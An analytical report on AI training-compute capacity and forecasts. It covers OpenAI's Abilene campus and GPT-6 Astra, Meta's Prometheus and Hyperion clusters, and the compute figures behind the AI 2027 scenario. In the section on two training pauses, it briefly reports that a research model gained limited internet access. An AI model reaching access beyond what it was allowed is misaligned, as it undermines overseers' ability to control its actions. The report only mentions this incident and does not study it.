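The evidence is strongest for the first six buildings. On September 10, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, totaling 618 MW. That is six times the 103 MW per building that Crusoe had reported. Epoch AI takes "delivered" to mean that the chips are installed and ready to use, because Oracle owns the chips and doesn't operate the buildings. That reading seems fair, though Magouyrk didn't say so explicitly.

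Nobody has confirmed that the last two buildings are running. Oracle gave no date for them in September, and Epoch AI inferred its date of November 1 from satellite images. In March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI thought Building 3 had started operating seven months later, in April, so it added seven months to the March date. It has since moved Building 3's opening to late May, which by the same reasoning gives a date of about November 18 for Building 8.

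Other images suggest that any delay is short. In late July, Buildings 5 to 8 all had roofs and workers were still fitting them out. Oracle delivered two of them within about six weeks. All eight buildings are probably running by early December, but this is not confirmed, and any projection that needs the full campus depends on it.

The last six buildings were originally due to be completed in mid-2026, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. On that schedule, a 116-day run on all 400,000 GPUs could have finished in October 2026. It now can't finish before late February 2027. A delay of four or five months is modest for a project estimated to cost $31 billion, but it moves the completion of the largest run the campus can support from 2026 to 2027.

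The same article gives 980,000 square feet and 200 MW for each of the first two buildings, but w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* (2025) gives almost the same numbers for the two buildings together, which matches Epoch AI's record. Multiplying 200 MW by the campus's eight buildings would give 1.6 GW of IT power, about twice the real figure.

### The expansion next door

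In September 2025, Stargate's partners announced a 600 MW expansion at another site in Abilene. Fortune (2025) reported that Oracle was promising OpenAI the "world's largest supercluster" once the main campus was complete. OpenAI and Oracle later dropped the expansion. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says this would cap the campus at 1.2 GW instead of about 2 GW. The article suggests OpenAI wanted to focus on other campuses and on making room for newer chips.

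Microsoft took over the expansion, according to the Associated Press article *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). Epoch AI lists Microsoft as both owner and user, and projected in June that the site would reach 740,000 H100-equivalents in September 2027 and 1.5 million that November. OpenAI's ceiling at Abilene therefore remains about 1 million H100-equivalents, whereas with the expansion it could have had about 2.5 million on adjoining land by the end of 2027.

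The campus also fell just short of Oracle's promise, since Colossus 2 has slightly more computing capacity. But if the estimates of Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 are right, SpaceXAI has about 870,000 H100-equivalents left there before subtracting any other contracts, which is fewer than OpenAI has at a complete Abilene.

### What GPT-6 Astra used

Lü reports that Aidan Clark, a research vice president at OpenAI, said the company had for the first time used more than 100,000 GPUs for pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs," according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the number of GPUs at "~100K+" and identified them as Grace Blackwell, the family that includes the GB200.

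The body of PC Gamer's article calls these 100,000 server racks, but its headline correctly calls them GPUs. At 72 GPUs per rack, 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs, 18 times the number at the finished campus.

The total number of operations is an outside estimate. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that an October 15 New York Times article put Astra's training at "nearly an octillion" calculations, or just under 10^27. He says the newspaper's numbers are based on Epoch AI's estimates. The Times figure for GPT-1, from 2018, is 18 quintillion (1.8×10^19), and Parekh describes the increase since then as fifty-million-fold. Multiplying these rounded numbers gives 9×10^26. Astra's run would then be almost twice the size of Grok 4's and more than 40 times the size of GPT-4's. It would also exceed the high estimate for GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI had predicted for GPT-6.

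The hardware is consistent with this. At 35 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, 100,000 GB200s perform:

100,000 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.35 = 8.75×10^19 FLOP/s

They would need 1.14×10^7 seconds, or 132 days, to reach 10^27 FLOP, and 119 days to reach 9×10^26. Training with 8-bit numbers is about 1.6 times as fast in practice, which would cut the times to 83 and 74 days. All four are normal lengths for a frontier run. These figures don't independently confirm Epoch AI's estimate, however, because Epoch AI may have reached it by much the same multiplication.

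### When the run took place

OpenAI hasn't given the dates of the run, but Thompson's *GPT 6* (2026), an independent analyst's timeline, estimates that training began around January 2026 and pretraining ended around July. July seems late. On August 1, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved open problems in mathematics, and The Information reported that CEO Sam Altman had been demonstrating the model in Washington that week. A model at that stage has normally been through a good deal of RL, so pretraining probably ended some time before July.

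The start date of Astra's pretraining is also uncertain. On March 12, Altman said that OpenAI was training a model "right now on the first site in Abilene" and that he expected it to be the best in the world. Thompson thinks he meant GPT-6, but he could also have meant GPT-5.5, which Brockman described as a new pretrained base. By Thompson's timeline, GPT-5.5 finished training that same month. If it took up most of Abilene until late March, Astra's pretraining had at most about 98 days before July. That is enough for 7×10^26 FLOP with 16-bit numbers or 1.2×10^27 with 8-bit numbers, so the Times figure is still plausible.

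Until late May, Abilene had only two working buildings, with about 100,000 GPUs. Astra's pretraining must therefore have used nearly all of them, unless it continued into the summer and spread to Buildings 3 and 4. A 90-day run on those GPUs at 16-bit precision would have used 6.8×10^26 FLOP, and a 150-day run at 8-bit precision would have used 1.8×10^27. The Times figure is in the lower half of that range. Since OpenAI probably used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the run, the true total could well be somewhat above 10^27, the threshold in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question.

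### What the estimate may leave out

Clark's figure of 100,000 GPUs was for pretraining, and Parekh's account doesn't make clear how much RL the Times figure includes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment," which suggests RL was substantial. If RL took half as many operations as pretraining and the estimate excludes it, the total would be about 1.4×10^27 FLOP.

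Safety work also makes Astra's total training compute harder to determine. Brockman said that much of Astra's compute went into safety and alignment, and Axios reports that Astra is the first OpenAI model trained with significant supervision from other models. Under Epoch AI's counting rule, safety training that adjusts Astra's parameters counts toward the total. It is less clear whether the compute used to run the supervising models counts, since it resembles the supporting work that the rule excludes.

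Even a leaked parameter count might not be enough to estimate Astra's training compute accurately. Latent.Space (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "lightly looped." In a looped model, each token passes through some of the same layers more than once. The model therefore performs more operations per parameter, and the standard formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, underestimates its compute. If half of the layers ran twice, for example, the formula would give only two thirds of the true figure.

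### Astra and the expectations of 2025

Forecasters in 2025 expected Abilene to grow faster than it did. One forecast from early that year predicted 400 to 600 MW of GB200s there by December, two to three times the 206 MW Epoch AI now records. Nesov treated the full campus of 400,000 chips as the training system of 2026. Astra used about a quarter as many chips, and OpenAI released it before the last two buildings opened.

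The chips performed roughly as expected, so the gap comes mainly from timing. A model released in September has to finish pretraining months earlier, on the hardware that was running at the start of the year. Nesov's later forecast of 1.3×10^27 FLOP for 2026 allows for this delay. It is based on 300 MW for pretraining, which is almost exactly the total power of Abilene's first two buildings.

Some older predictions were too pessimistic. In a March 2024 post that Thompson reproduces, the former Google engineer Kyle Corbitt relayed a Microsoft engineer's complaint that putting more than 100,000 H100s in a single state would bring down the power grid. The engineer was working on what Corbitt called the GPT-6 training cluster. Abilene now has the equivalent of at least 764,000 H100s, with a new 1 GW substation and its own gas turbines.

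Astra also shows roughly when OpenAI returned to very large pretraining runs. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models. OpenAI reached about that size with Astra, 13 months after it released GPT-5.

The run was not extreme as a share of OpenAI's resources. The 100,000 GPUs equal about 253,000 H100s, or 15 percent of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Its 2024 spending suggests the same share for a final run. At $1.50 to $2 per H100-equivalent-hour, running them for 132 days would cost $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion, around 3 percent of the $50 billion that Brockman said OpenAI would spend on compute in 2026. RL and experiments would add to that cost.

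### The next 400,000 GPUs

Huang also said that 400,000 GPUs would come online next. PC Gamer doesn't say where, but the number matches the finished Abilene campus. If one run used all of them, its size would depend mainly on how long it lasted:

| Length of run | 16-bit, 35 percent utilization | 8-bit, 28 percent utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 116 days | 3.5×10^27 FLOP | 5.6×10^27 FLOP |
| 132 days | 4.0×10^27 FLOP | 6.4×10^27 FLOP |
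| 262 days (8.6 months) | 7.9×10^27 FLOP | 1.3×10^28 FLOP |

The campus would need 207 days to reach 10^28 FLOP with 8-bit numbers, or 331 days with 16-bit numbers. A run that started on November 1 would get there in late May or late September 2027, respectively.

These totals may be optimistic for a first attempt. OpenAI has never announced a run on close to 400,000 GPUs, and failures become more frequent as a run uses more GPUs. If utilization fell to 25 percent, the 116-day total at 16-bit precision would be 2.5×10^27 FLOP. OpenAI may also want some of the GPUs for other work. TechRepublic describes the buildings' network as designed for both training and answering users' requests.

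On the other hand, if OpenAI's fleet grows to the projected 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, Abilene will make up about 15 percent of it, the same share that Astra's GPUs made up a year earlier. OpenAI could therefore quadruple the number of GPUs in its largest run without devoting a larger share of its fleet to training. This is a better argument for a run of 3×10^27 to 6×10^27 FLOP in 2027 than the size of the campus alone, although it depends on the fleet growing as projected.

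Training data shouldn't prevent a run of this size either. Parekh cites Epoch AI's estimate that all public human text comes to about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to a quadrillion. A run of 3.5×10^27 FLOP could train a model with 1.9 trillion active parameters on 300 trillion tokens. Much of that text is low quality, so OpenAI would probably train on less of it and repeat the best parts or add synthetic data.

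OpenAI's next option for a larger run in Texas is the Shackelford County site, 20 kilometers from Abilene. Light travels that distance in fiber in about 0.1 milliseconds, so delay would hardly matter if OpenAI linked the two sites. Timing is the bigger obstacle, because Epoch AI found no computing equipment online at Shackelford in July 2026, and its June data project 310,000 H100-equivalents there in January 2027. The finished site would have more than three times Abilene's computing capacity, but it would use newer chips. Mixing those with Abilene's Blackwell chips in one pretraining run would be awkward, so OpenAI may prefer to wait and train on Shackelford alone.

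### Reports of a larger model

OpenAI may already have begun a larger run, but the evidence is secondhand. *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a SemiAnalysis memo to clients dated July 9, 2026. According to the memo, OpenAI had overcome its problems with pretraining and was working on a much larger model, code-named Doug. In August, an X user called ChrisGPT wrote that Doug would be OpenAI's largest pretraining run so far, was separate from GPT-6 and would probably appear before November.

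Thompson's timeline contradicts this, listing Doug as the internal name for GPT-6 Astra and Bel as the name for its expected successor. If Thompson is right, the "much larger" model in the memo was Astra, and the reports contain no information about a later run. OpenAI hasn't confirmed either version, and neither includes a GPU count or a FLOP figure. Until OpenAI confirms one, Doug shouldn't count as a data point for 2026 or 2027.

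### Two pauses in training

Hardware projections assume that a company trains continuously once its chips work, but OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 for safety reasons. According to Thompson, the first pause affected RL and lasted from August 14 to 28, shortly before Astra's release. The second lasted from September 20 to October 1 and covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI explained in its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* that a research model had gained limited internet access.

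The pauses lasted 25 days in total. Losing that much time would make a 116-day run take 22 percent longer, or reduce its compute by 22 percent if OpenAI kept to the original end date. On 300,000 GPUs, the number Oracle had delivered by September, a run would lose 2.3×10^25 FLOP at 16-bit precision for each day of pause, slightly more than the compute used to train GPT-4. OpenAI can use the chips to serve customers during a pause.

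Safety work can also delay a model after training. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add tests after determining that the model's cybersecurity abilities could reach the company's "critical" threshold. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. If a full-campus run at Abilene began in November and finished pretraining in late February 2027, OpenAI would have three months for RL, testing and these reviews before the RAND question closes at the end of May. By Thompson's dates, Astra was released about one to two months after pretraining ended, or longer if pretraining ended before July.

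## Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion clusters

Meta is building two very large AI clusters for its own use. Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, could support a training run of about 3×10^27 to 5×10^27 FLOP that finishes in 2027. Hyperion, in Louisiana, will be several times larger but is not due to open until January 2028. Meta trained its newest models, the Muse Wonder series, at Prometheus, but it does not appear to have published a compute figure for any Muse model.

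### Prometheus is behind the earlier estimates

In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had 490,000 H100-equivalents in February and 760,000 in late May, and projected 1.0 million for October. Its *Meta Prometheus*, updated on October 2, lowers these figures to 419,000 from January into the summer and 536,000 at the end of August, and projects close to a million only in July 2027.

The difference seems to come mostly from buildings that looked finished but had no power. In May, satellite images showed five of Meta's tent-like structures complete on the outside, while work continued around them and at the gas plant next door. On August 31, a company called RAAD filmed the area with an infrared drone. About 69 percent of the plant's 200 MW of turbines were running, and four of the six tents it supplies had hot roof vents. Epoch AI therefore counted four tents as operational.

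On the new figures, Amazon's New Carlisle campus, not Prometheus, was the largest AI data center in May, with about 690,000 H100-equivalents. That is only 9 percent below the record in the June data, so the long-term growth trend hardly changes, but a projection for Meta changes a lot.

The ceilings in the table assume that one run uses the whole site for 116 days, at 35 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers or 28 percent with 8-bit numbers.

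| Date | H100-equivalents | IT power | Ceiling, 16-bit (FLOP) | Ceiling, 8-bit (FLOP) | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 419,000 | 368 MW | 1.5×10^27 | 2.3×10^27 | May 2026 |
| August 2026 | 536,000 | 471 MW | 1.9×10^27 | 3.0×10^27 | December 2026 |
| November 2026 (projected) | 770,000 | 676 MW | 2.7×10^27 | 4.3×10^27 | March 2027 |
| July 2027 (projected) | 989,000 | 868 MW | 3.4×10^27 | 5.5×10^27 | November 2027 |
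| July 2028 (projected) | 1,164,000 | 1,022 MW | 4.0×10^27 | 6.5×10^27 | October 2028 |

The November 2026 row depends on two gas plants reaching full power. The dates in the source documents range from "third quarter of 2026" to "late 2026," and in early September the second plant's turbines were installed but not yet running. If the plants are on time, an 8.6-month run starting in December could reach 6×10^27 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or almost 10^28 with 8-bit numbers, by late August 2027.

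More than 11 percent of the accelerators at Prometheus have failed or are sitting idle as spares, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta✴, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), which relays a report in The Register based on Meta's own information. Excluding these chips, which are unavailable for training, lowers every ceiling in the table by about a ninth.

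Newer chips could increase the site's computing capacity. Meta engineers Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) write in *Inside Prometheus* that the site has two Nvidia platforms and that a third, based on Rubin, will arrive soon. Epoch AI assumes Blackwell chips throughout. If the three buildings due between January and mid-July 2027 got Rubin chips instead, the site could have around 1.26 million H100-equivalents once the last one opens, though Meta would probably not want to mix the two generations in one pretraining run.

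The engineers also expect the finished cluster to have roughly 1 million GPUs, which is hard to reconcile with its power capacity. A million Blackwell packages would need more than 2 GW of IT power, and Meta has described Prometheus as a 1 GW cluster. Epoch AI's projection for 2028 implies about 460,000 packages, or 920,000 dies, so the two figures would roughly match if Meta were counting dies. But the engineers' article counts a rack system of 72 packages as 72 GPUs. Perhaps Meta plans to expand the site beyond what outsiders have found. Until that is clear, the power figures are a safer basis for a ceiling than the million GPUs, which would more than double it.

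### Tents, gas turbines and leased buildings

Meta used to build H-shaped data centers, which were very energy-efficient but slow to finish. According to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026), a summary of an interview, the H-shaped design took two to two and a half years to build, and a later rectangular one took 12 to 15 months. Meta aimed to build the tents in six months.

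Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, describe light structures with prefabricated power and cooling modules and no diesel generators. They thought Meta might have to shut down some work on the hottest summer days. A shutdown is tolerable for training, which can resume from a saved copy of the model, but it would lengthen the run.

The tents at the northern end of the site went up quickly, but their power supply took longer. Builders began clearing land around June 2025 and had roofs on the first five tents by January 2026. All of them looked complete in August. If their gas plant reaches full power at the end of November, the project will have taken 18 months, longer than Meta's rectangular buildings were supposed to take. A forecast that applied the six-month target to this site would have been a year too early.

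Meta turned to gas because the local grid couldn't meet its power needs. The energy company Williams is helping Meta build two 200 MW plants next to the tents. A third plant, of up to 250 MW, should be ready in the third quarter of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that the last six tents won't start operating until then, even though they already look finished.

Meta also leases buildings. Patel and colleagues found that Meta signed leases for more future capacity than any other large cloud company in the second half of 2024, and that most of this capacity was in Ohio. Three buildings leased from the developer Vantage account for all the growth projected for Prometheus between December 2026 and July 2027.

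### How far the site works as one cluster

Prometheus runs the length of a business park and combines tents, leased buildings and ordinary data centers. Lee and colleagues describe these as "functioning as a single machine," a description the design partly supports.

Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) explains that each building has its own network and an extra layer of switches connects the buildings. Chips can exchange data much faster within a building than between buildings, because each building's connection to the extra layer typically has only about 22% of the capacity its chips could use if they all sent data at once. Engineers would therefore keep each copy of a model inside one building and exchange only gradients between buildings.

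The links appear fast enough for a training run across the whole site, and the buildings are close enough together that distance should not prevent one either. Meta gives 16 to 48 petabits per second as an example of the capacity between two regions. For a model with 5 trillion parameters, 16-bit gradients total 80 terabits, which would take 5 milliseconds to send at the low end of that range. A training step takes seconds.

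Failures could be harder to manage. Lee and colleagues report one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours during the Muse Wonder runs, about 50 percent better than the rate for Reflection's Beam. They also report goodput above 85 percent for pretraining and 90 percent for RL. They have since improved the interval to 54,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would still be interrupted every 32 minutes. A run on the 460,000 Blackwell packages projected for 2028 would be interrupted every seven minutes, and Meta could lose only about a minute each time if it wanted to keep goodput at 85 percent.

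Meta has joined buildings into one cluster before. Converge Digest reports that the company made room for a cluster of 129,000 H100s by emptying five neighboring data centers, digging new fiber trenches and using custom robots to move racks. But training runs don't always use a whole cluster. According to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, a newsletter article using Meta's figures, training jobs in 2022 used 128 to 512 GPUs on clusters of about 6,000. A year later, jobs used 16,000 GPUs on clusters of 16,000 to 24,000.

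It seems fair to treat Prometheus as one training system when calculating a ceiling on the size of a training run. Meta hasn't said how many GPUs or buildings the Muse Wonder runs used, so it is unknown whether the company has used Prometheus that way yet.

### The compute behind the Muse models

Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, was released on April 8, 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* calls it the first step on a "scaling" path, and later announcements describe a scaling ladder of increasingly large models. The Muse Wonder models followed on October 12. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) confirms that they were trained at Prometheus and use larger base models than Muse Spark, but gives no parameter, token or FLOP count.

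Meta's hardware only loosely limits how much compute Muse Spark's training could have used. In October 2025, Prometheus had the equivalent of 87,000 H100s, fewer than the 129,000 H100s in Meta's older cluster. In 116 days, the older cluster could perform 4.5×10^26 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or 7×10^26 with 8-bit numbers. The training probably used no more than that, unless Meta combined several clusters or did much of the training after Prometheus expanded in January.

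Training Muse Wonder for 116 days on all of Prometheus as it stood from January would have taken 1.5×10^27 to 2.3×10^27 FLOP. Meta's AI lab had about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it used 15 percent of them, the share that fits OpenAI's spending, the run would have taken 5×10^26 to 8×10^26 FLOP. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra, just under 10^27 FLOP, falls between these two ranges, so there is no good basis for saying which company's run was larger.

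### Hyperion and the start of 2028

Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated in September 2026, shows no computing capacity in operation. It projects 4.1 million H100-equivalents (up from 3.7 million in the June data) and 1,632 MW of IT power on January 1, 2028. A 116-day run started that day would finish in late April. To finish one by the end of 2027, Meta would have to open the first phase by early September 2027, almost four months earlier than projected. That gap is outside Epoch AI's usual three-month margin for record-holding sites.

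The January date comes from a Meta blog post and an assumption about when three gas turbines will be ready. Measured AI gives Meta's target only as "beginning in 2028," and January 1 is the earliest date consistent with that.

Part of the site could open sooner. By April 2026, the first two buildings had roofs and most of their cooling equipment, and Epoch AI expected power stations for a 1.8 GW load to be in service by December. TBPN Digest gives 400 MW per building. If that figure is total power, a single building with the projected chips would have about 800,000 H100-equivalents, as many as Prometheus at the start of 2027. If one or two buildings opened in mid-2027, they would matter for that year's runs, but nobody has published a date for that.

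The ceiling for a 2028 run depends heavily on precision. The projection implies more than twice as many H100-equivalents per megawatt as at Prometheus, so it presumably assumes Rubin chips, whose advantage is much larger with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. For 116 days on the whole first phase, the results are:

- With 8-bit numbers at 28 percent utilization, 2.3×10^28 FLOP.
- With 16-bit numbers at 35 percent utilization, 6.6×10^27 FLOP.

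Meta's larger plans for Hyperion matter even less for the next two years. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*, reports that the company raised its infrastructure budget from $10 billion to $50 billion. The new budget can hardly include the chips, because Epoch AI puts the first phase alone at $61.8 billion. 李, in *Meta再砸400亿美元，加码路易斯安那州数据中心*, gives 2036 as the expected completion date for all 5 GW. The local utility, Entergy, has asked to add 4.5 GW of gas, solar and storage capacity, but Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that the full 5 GW will be at this one site.

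### Why Meta might not make the largest run

No analyst appears to have published a FLOP projection for a specific Meta run. In July 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Meta's growth in training compute would "rival even that of OAI" (OpenAI), but only subscribers can see the underlying numbers. They also expected Hyperion to be the world's largest single campus by the end of 2027, with more than 1.5 GW of IT power, which is close to Epoch AI's current projection.

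Meta already had plenty of chips but used many of them to choose posts and advertisements. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on Meta's Project Prometheus* (2025) gives this as the reason Meta was late in building up compute for frontier models. In early 2025 Meta told investors that most of its capital spending supported its core business. Meta rebuilt the Prometheus site for frontier models, but it is less clear how it divides its other sites. Epoch AI's *Meta Montgomery*, *Meta Rosemount*, *Meta Jeffersonville*, *Meta Cheyenne* and *Meta Aiken* put five of them at a combined 914,000 H100-equivalents, far more than Prometheus had in August. These sites could generate attempts for RL, serve users or rank posts.

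Meta also has reason to favor models that are cheap to run, because it wants its products to reach billions of people. It is offering Muse Wonder to subscribers first, in its Muse app, and plans to use it to develop specialized models for everyone else. One large run could justify its cost this way, by improving many smaller models. But a company that mainly needs efficient models might still prefer to use its next chips for distillation and RL.

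The failure of Llama 4 Behemoth is another reason for caution. Patel and colleagues blame it partly on untested design choices and a change of data source during the run. With a scaling ladder, Meta can find such mistakes on smaller models, but it will reach the largest size later. SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* suggests that even Muse Spark could be seen as a relative step back.

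Muse Wonder's results give Meta some reason to keep training larger models. Meta found that Muse Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than Muse Spark 1.3's results would predict, and credits the larger base model. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Meta's engineers say they are expanding Prometheus with the next frontier models in mind, but they don't give a date or size for any of them.

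Using all of Prometheus's 770,000 H100-equivalents for 116 days would also take $4.3 billion worth of computing time, at $2 per H100-equivalent-hour, although Meta owns the chips and would mostly give up other work rather than spend that money. By early 2027, Prometheus and the five other sites should have about 2.1 million H100-equivalents. A 116-day run on 15 percent of them would reach 1.1×10^27 to 1.7×10^27 FLOP, compared with 2.9×10^27 to 4.7×10^27 for all of Prometheus at that time. The lower range is the better guess for Meta's next large run, unless the company gives a single model about 40 percent of the compute at these six sites.

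## Training compute in the 2025 scenarios of rapid AI progress

Forecasts of AI capabilities usually start with a forecast of training compute. The best-known example from 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), describes a fictional US company called OpenBrain. By late 2025, OpenBrain has used 10^27 FLOP to train its newest public model, and its new data centers will be able to train one with 10^28 FLOP. OpenAI had roughly as many chips in late 2025 as the scenario's calculations assume, but its training runs have been much smaller than OpenBrain's.

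For 2025 and 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, its compute figures also depend on events in the story. OpenBrain's AI systems speed up its research, its revenue pays for more chips, and it moves chips from training to experiments. The 2027 figures therefore can't count as independent support for the scenario. The compute figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario. Dean calls his estimates of chip production and ownership informed, but describes his estimate of how a company divides its chips as "a best guess not an informed forecast."

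### Rebuilding the 10^28 figure

In late 2025 OpenBrain has 2.5 million H100-equivalents on several campuses across the country, with fiber connecting them. It has spent $100 billion on them, and they draw 2 GW. A footnote gives the run length as 150 days, or 1.296×10^7 seconds. Dean counts 16-bit operations and uses 30 percent utilization for a company's yearly compute budget, which gives:

2.5 million × 10^15 × 0.3 × 1.296×10^7 = 9.7×10^27 FLOP

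OpenBrain could reach this figure only by using every chip on every campus to train one model for five months, so it is an upper limit. The figure is 500 times GPT-4's training compute, not the 1,000 times given in the scenario.

Dean assumes that a leading company uses 40 percent of its chips for training. Forty percent of the ceiling of roughly 10^28 FLOP is 3.9×10^27 FLOP, about the size he gives for Agent-1, the model OpenBrain finishes in early 2026. Using the full ceiling as the forecast for the next model would overstate its training compute by a factor of 2.5.

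### From world chip production to five models

Dean expects the world's stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. That is about 2.25-fold a year, with chips becoming 1.35 times as efficient and production growing 1.65-fold. He thinks production is limited by advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and by the manufacture of the fast memory itself. Capacity for each doubles every year, but he divides that growth by 1.2 because the newer parts are harder to make. He doesn't expect the supply of silicon wafers to limit production until after 2027, when he expects it to slow production growth to about 1.25-fold a year.

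The leading company's share of the stock rises from about 5 percent at the end of 2024 to between 15 and 20 percent at the end of 2027. Its compute therefore grows 3.4-fold a year, or about 40-fold in three years. The figures in the table are the product of Dean's inputs at 30 percent utilization, with the first and last months of each period counted in full.

| Model | Training period | World stock (H100-equivalents) | Company's share | Share for training | Calculated run (FLOP) | Dean's figure (FLOP) |
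|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 to May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 1.5×10^27 | 1×10^27 |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 to Feb 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 4.1×10^27 | 4×10^27 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 to Mar 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 1.8×10^28 | 2×10^28 |
| Agent-3 | Mar to Aug 2027 | 60 million | 16% | 24% | 1.1×10^28 | 1×10^28 more |
| Agent-4 | Aug to Dec 2027 | 80 million | 18% | 20% | 1.1×10^28 | 1×10^28 more |

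OpenBrain does no large pretraining run in 2027 and spends almost all its training compute on post-training, so the compute used for Agent-3 and Agent-4 adds to Agent-2's total. This brings the total for Agent-4 to about 4×10^28 FLOP.

The arithmetic is sound, but some inputs are extreme. Each model receives all the compute OpenBrain uses for training during that model's training period. Agent-2's training lasts a year, longer than the roughly nine months that Epoch AI considers the useful maximum. Agent-1 needs 648,000 H100-equivalents from July 2025, when the largest real data center had about 300,000, so OpenBrain would have had to train it across several sites.

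### Training, experiments and AI workers

Dean divides the leading company's compute as follows:

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| AI research workers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
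| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The first four rows add up to 65 percent for 2024, fairly close to the 74 percent of compute spending that OpenAI devoted to R&D that year. But the split within R&D is very different. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took about 7 percent of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024, while Dean gives training runs 40 percent and experiments only 4 percent.

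Some of the gap is a matter of definition, since Dean's category could include failed and unreleased models. But his own example for 2024 also falls short of the 40 percent. In it, 100,000 H100s do pretraining for four months and the same number do RL for two and a half months, which together use about 22 percent of the yearly chip time of a company with 250,000 H100s.

The AI workers are copies of OpenBrain's own models doing research. In early 2027 they use about 400,000 H100-equivalents, which Dean estimates is enough to run 300,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model at 230 tokens per second each. By the end of the year the company runs 600,000 copies of a smaller model at 430 tokens per second. The speed depends mostly on how fast chips can read from memory, so he assumes OpenBrain has designed a chip with 200 times an H100's memory bandwidth.

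Dean keeps the workers' share at 6 percent because he expects research labor to become abundant and experiments to become the bottleneck. The share may turn out higher. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven research used 12 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute, which was about 7 percent of the company's total compute if R&D's share had not changed since 2025. Dean's figure for 2026 is 4 percent.

### Could anyone buy that many chips in 2027?

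One reader of the scenario asked whether investors would pay for such large runs after the disappointment of GPT-4.5. Vladimir Nesov estimated that if revenue kept tripling every year and investment grew with it, a company might be able to raise $150 billion for chips of Nvidia's Rubin generation. That would buy 30,000 racks drawing 5 GW in total, enough for a run of 5×10^28 FLOP with 16-bit numbers in 2027. The run would use only about $15 billion worth of the cluster's time, but the company would need the whole cluster first.

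Nesov considered this borderline implausible. Nvidia and its suppliers would have to build factories well ahead of demand, and he doubted they would do so before the money appeared. Buyers also had a reason to wait, because the much larger Rubin Ultra was due about a year after Rubin. He thought 0.5 to 2 GW of Rubin chips for one company by early 2027 was more likely.

Dean, who posts as romeo, accepted much of the criticism of the hardware timing. Nesov's maximum for late 2026 was 10^28 FLOP at 16 bits, and Dean replied that this was the size of his early version of Agent-2. He agreed that 4 GW of ordinary Rubin chips seemed sudden, and said he had written the forecast before he knew about Rubin Ultra. In its defense, he argued that by 2027 the scenario's rapid AI progress creates urgent demand for experiments and for chips to run automated researchers. He stressed that the scenario is a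 modal forecast, not a median, and describes a plausible story on the faster side of what the team expected.

That defense is reasonable for a scenario, but evidence from the supply chain gives the 2027 figures little support. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 now makes the doubt about money look weaker, while the doubt about supply has held up better. OpenAI's Shackelford site is due to get chips newer than Blackwell, yet it should have only 310,000 H100-equivalents in January 2027.

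Dean forecast that the Rubin chip would reach six times the H100's 16-bit speed. Nvidia's figures show four times at 16 bits and almost nine times at 8 bits, so his forecast was too high for companies using 16-bit precision and too low for those using 8-bit.

### The scenario's assumptions in December 2026

The web edition of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) includes yearly figures for OpenBrain's power and spending. The table compares these figures and Dean's estimates with the real ones, using OpenAI as the leading company.

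| Assumption | Scenario or supplement | Best evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20.2 million sold |
| Leading company's chips, late 2025 | 1.6 million in the supplement, 2.5 million in the scenario | 1.74 million |
| Leading company's power, late 2025 | 2 GW | 1.9 GW |
| Leading company's power, end of 2026 | 6 GW | 5 to 6 GW (forecast) |
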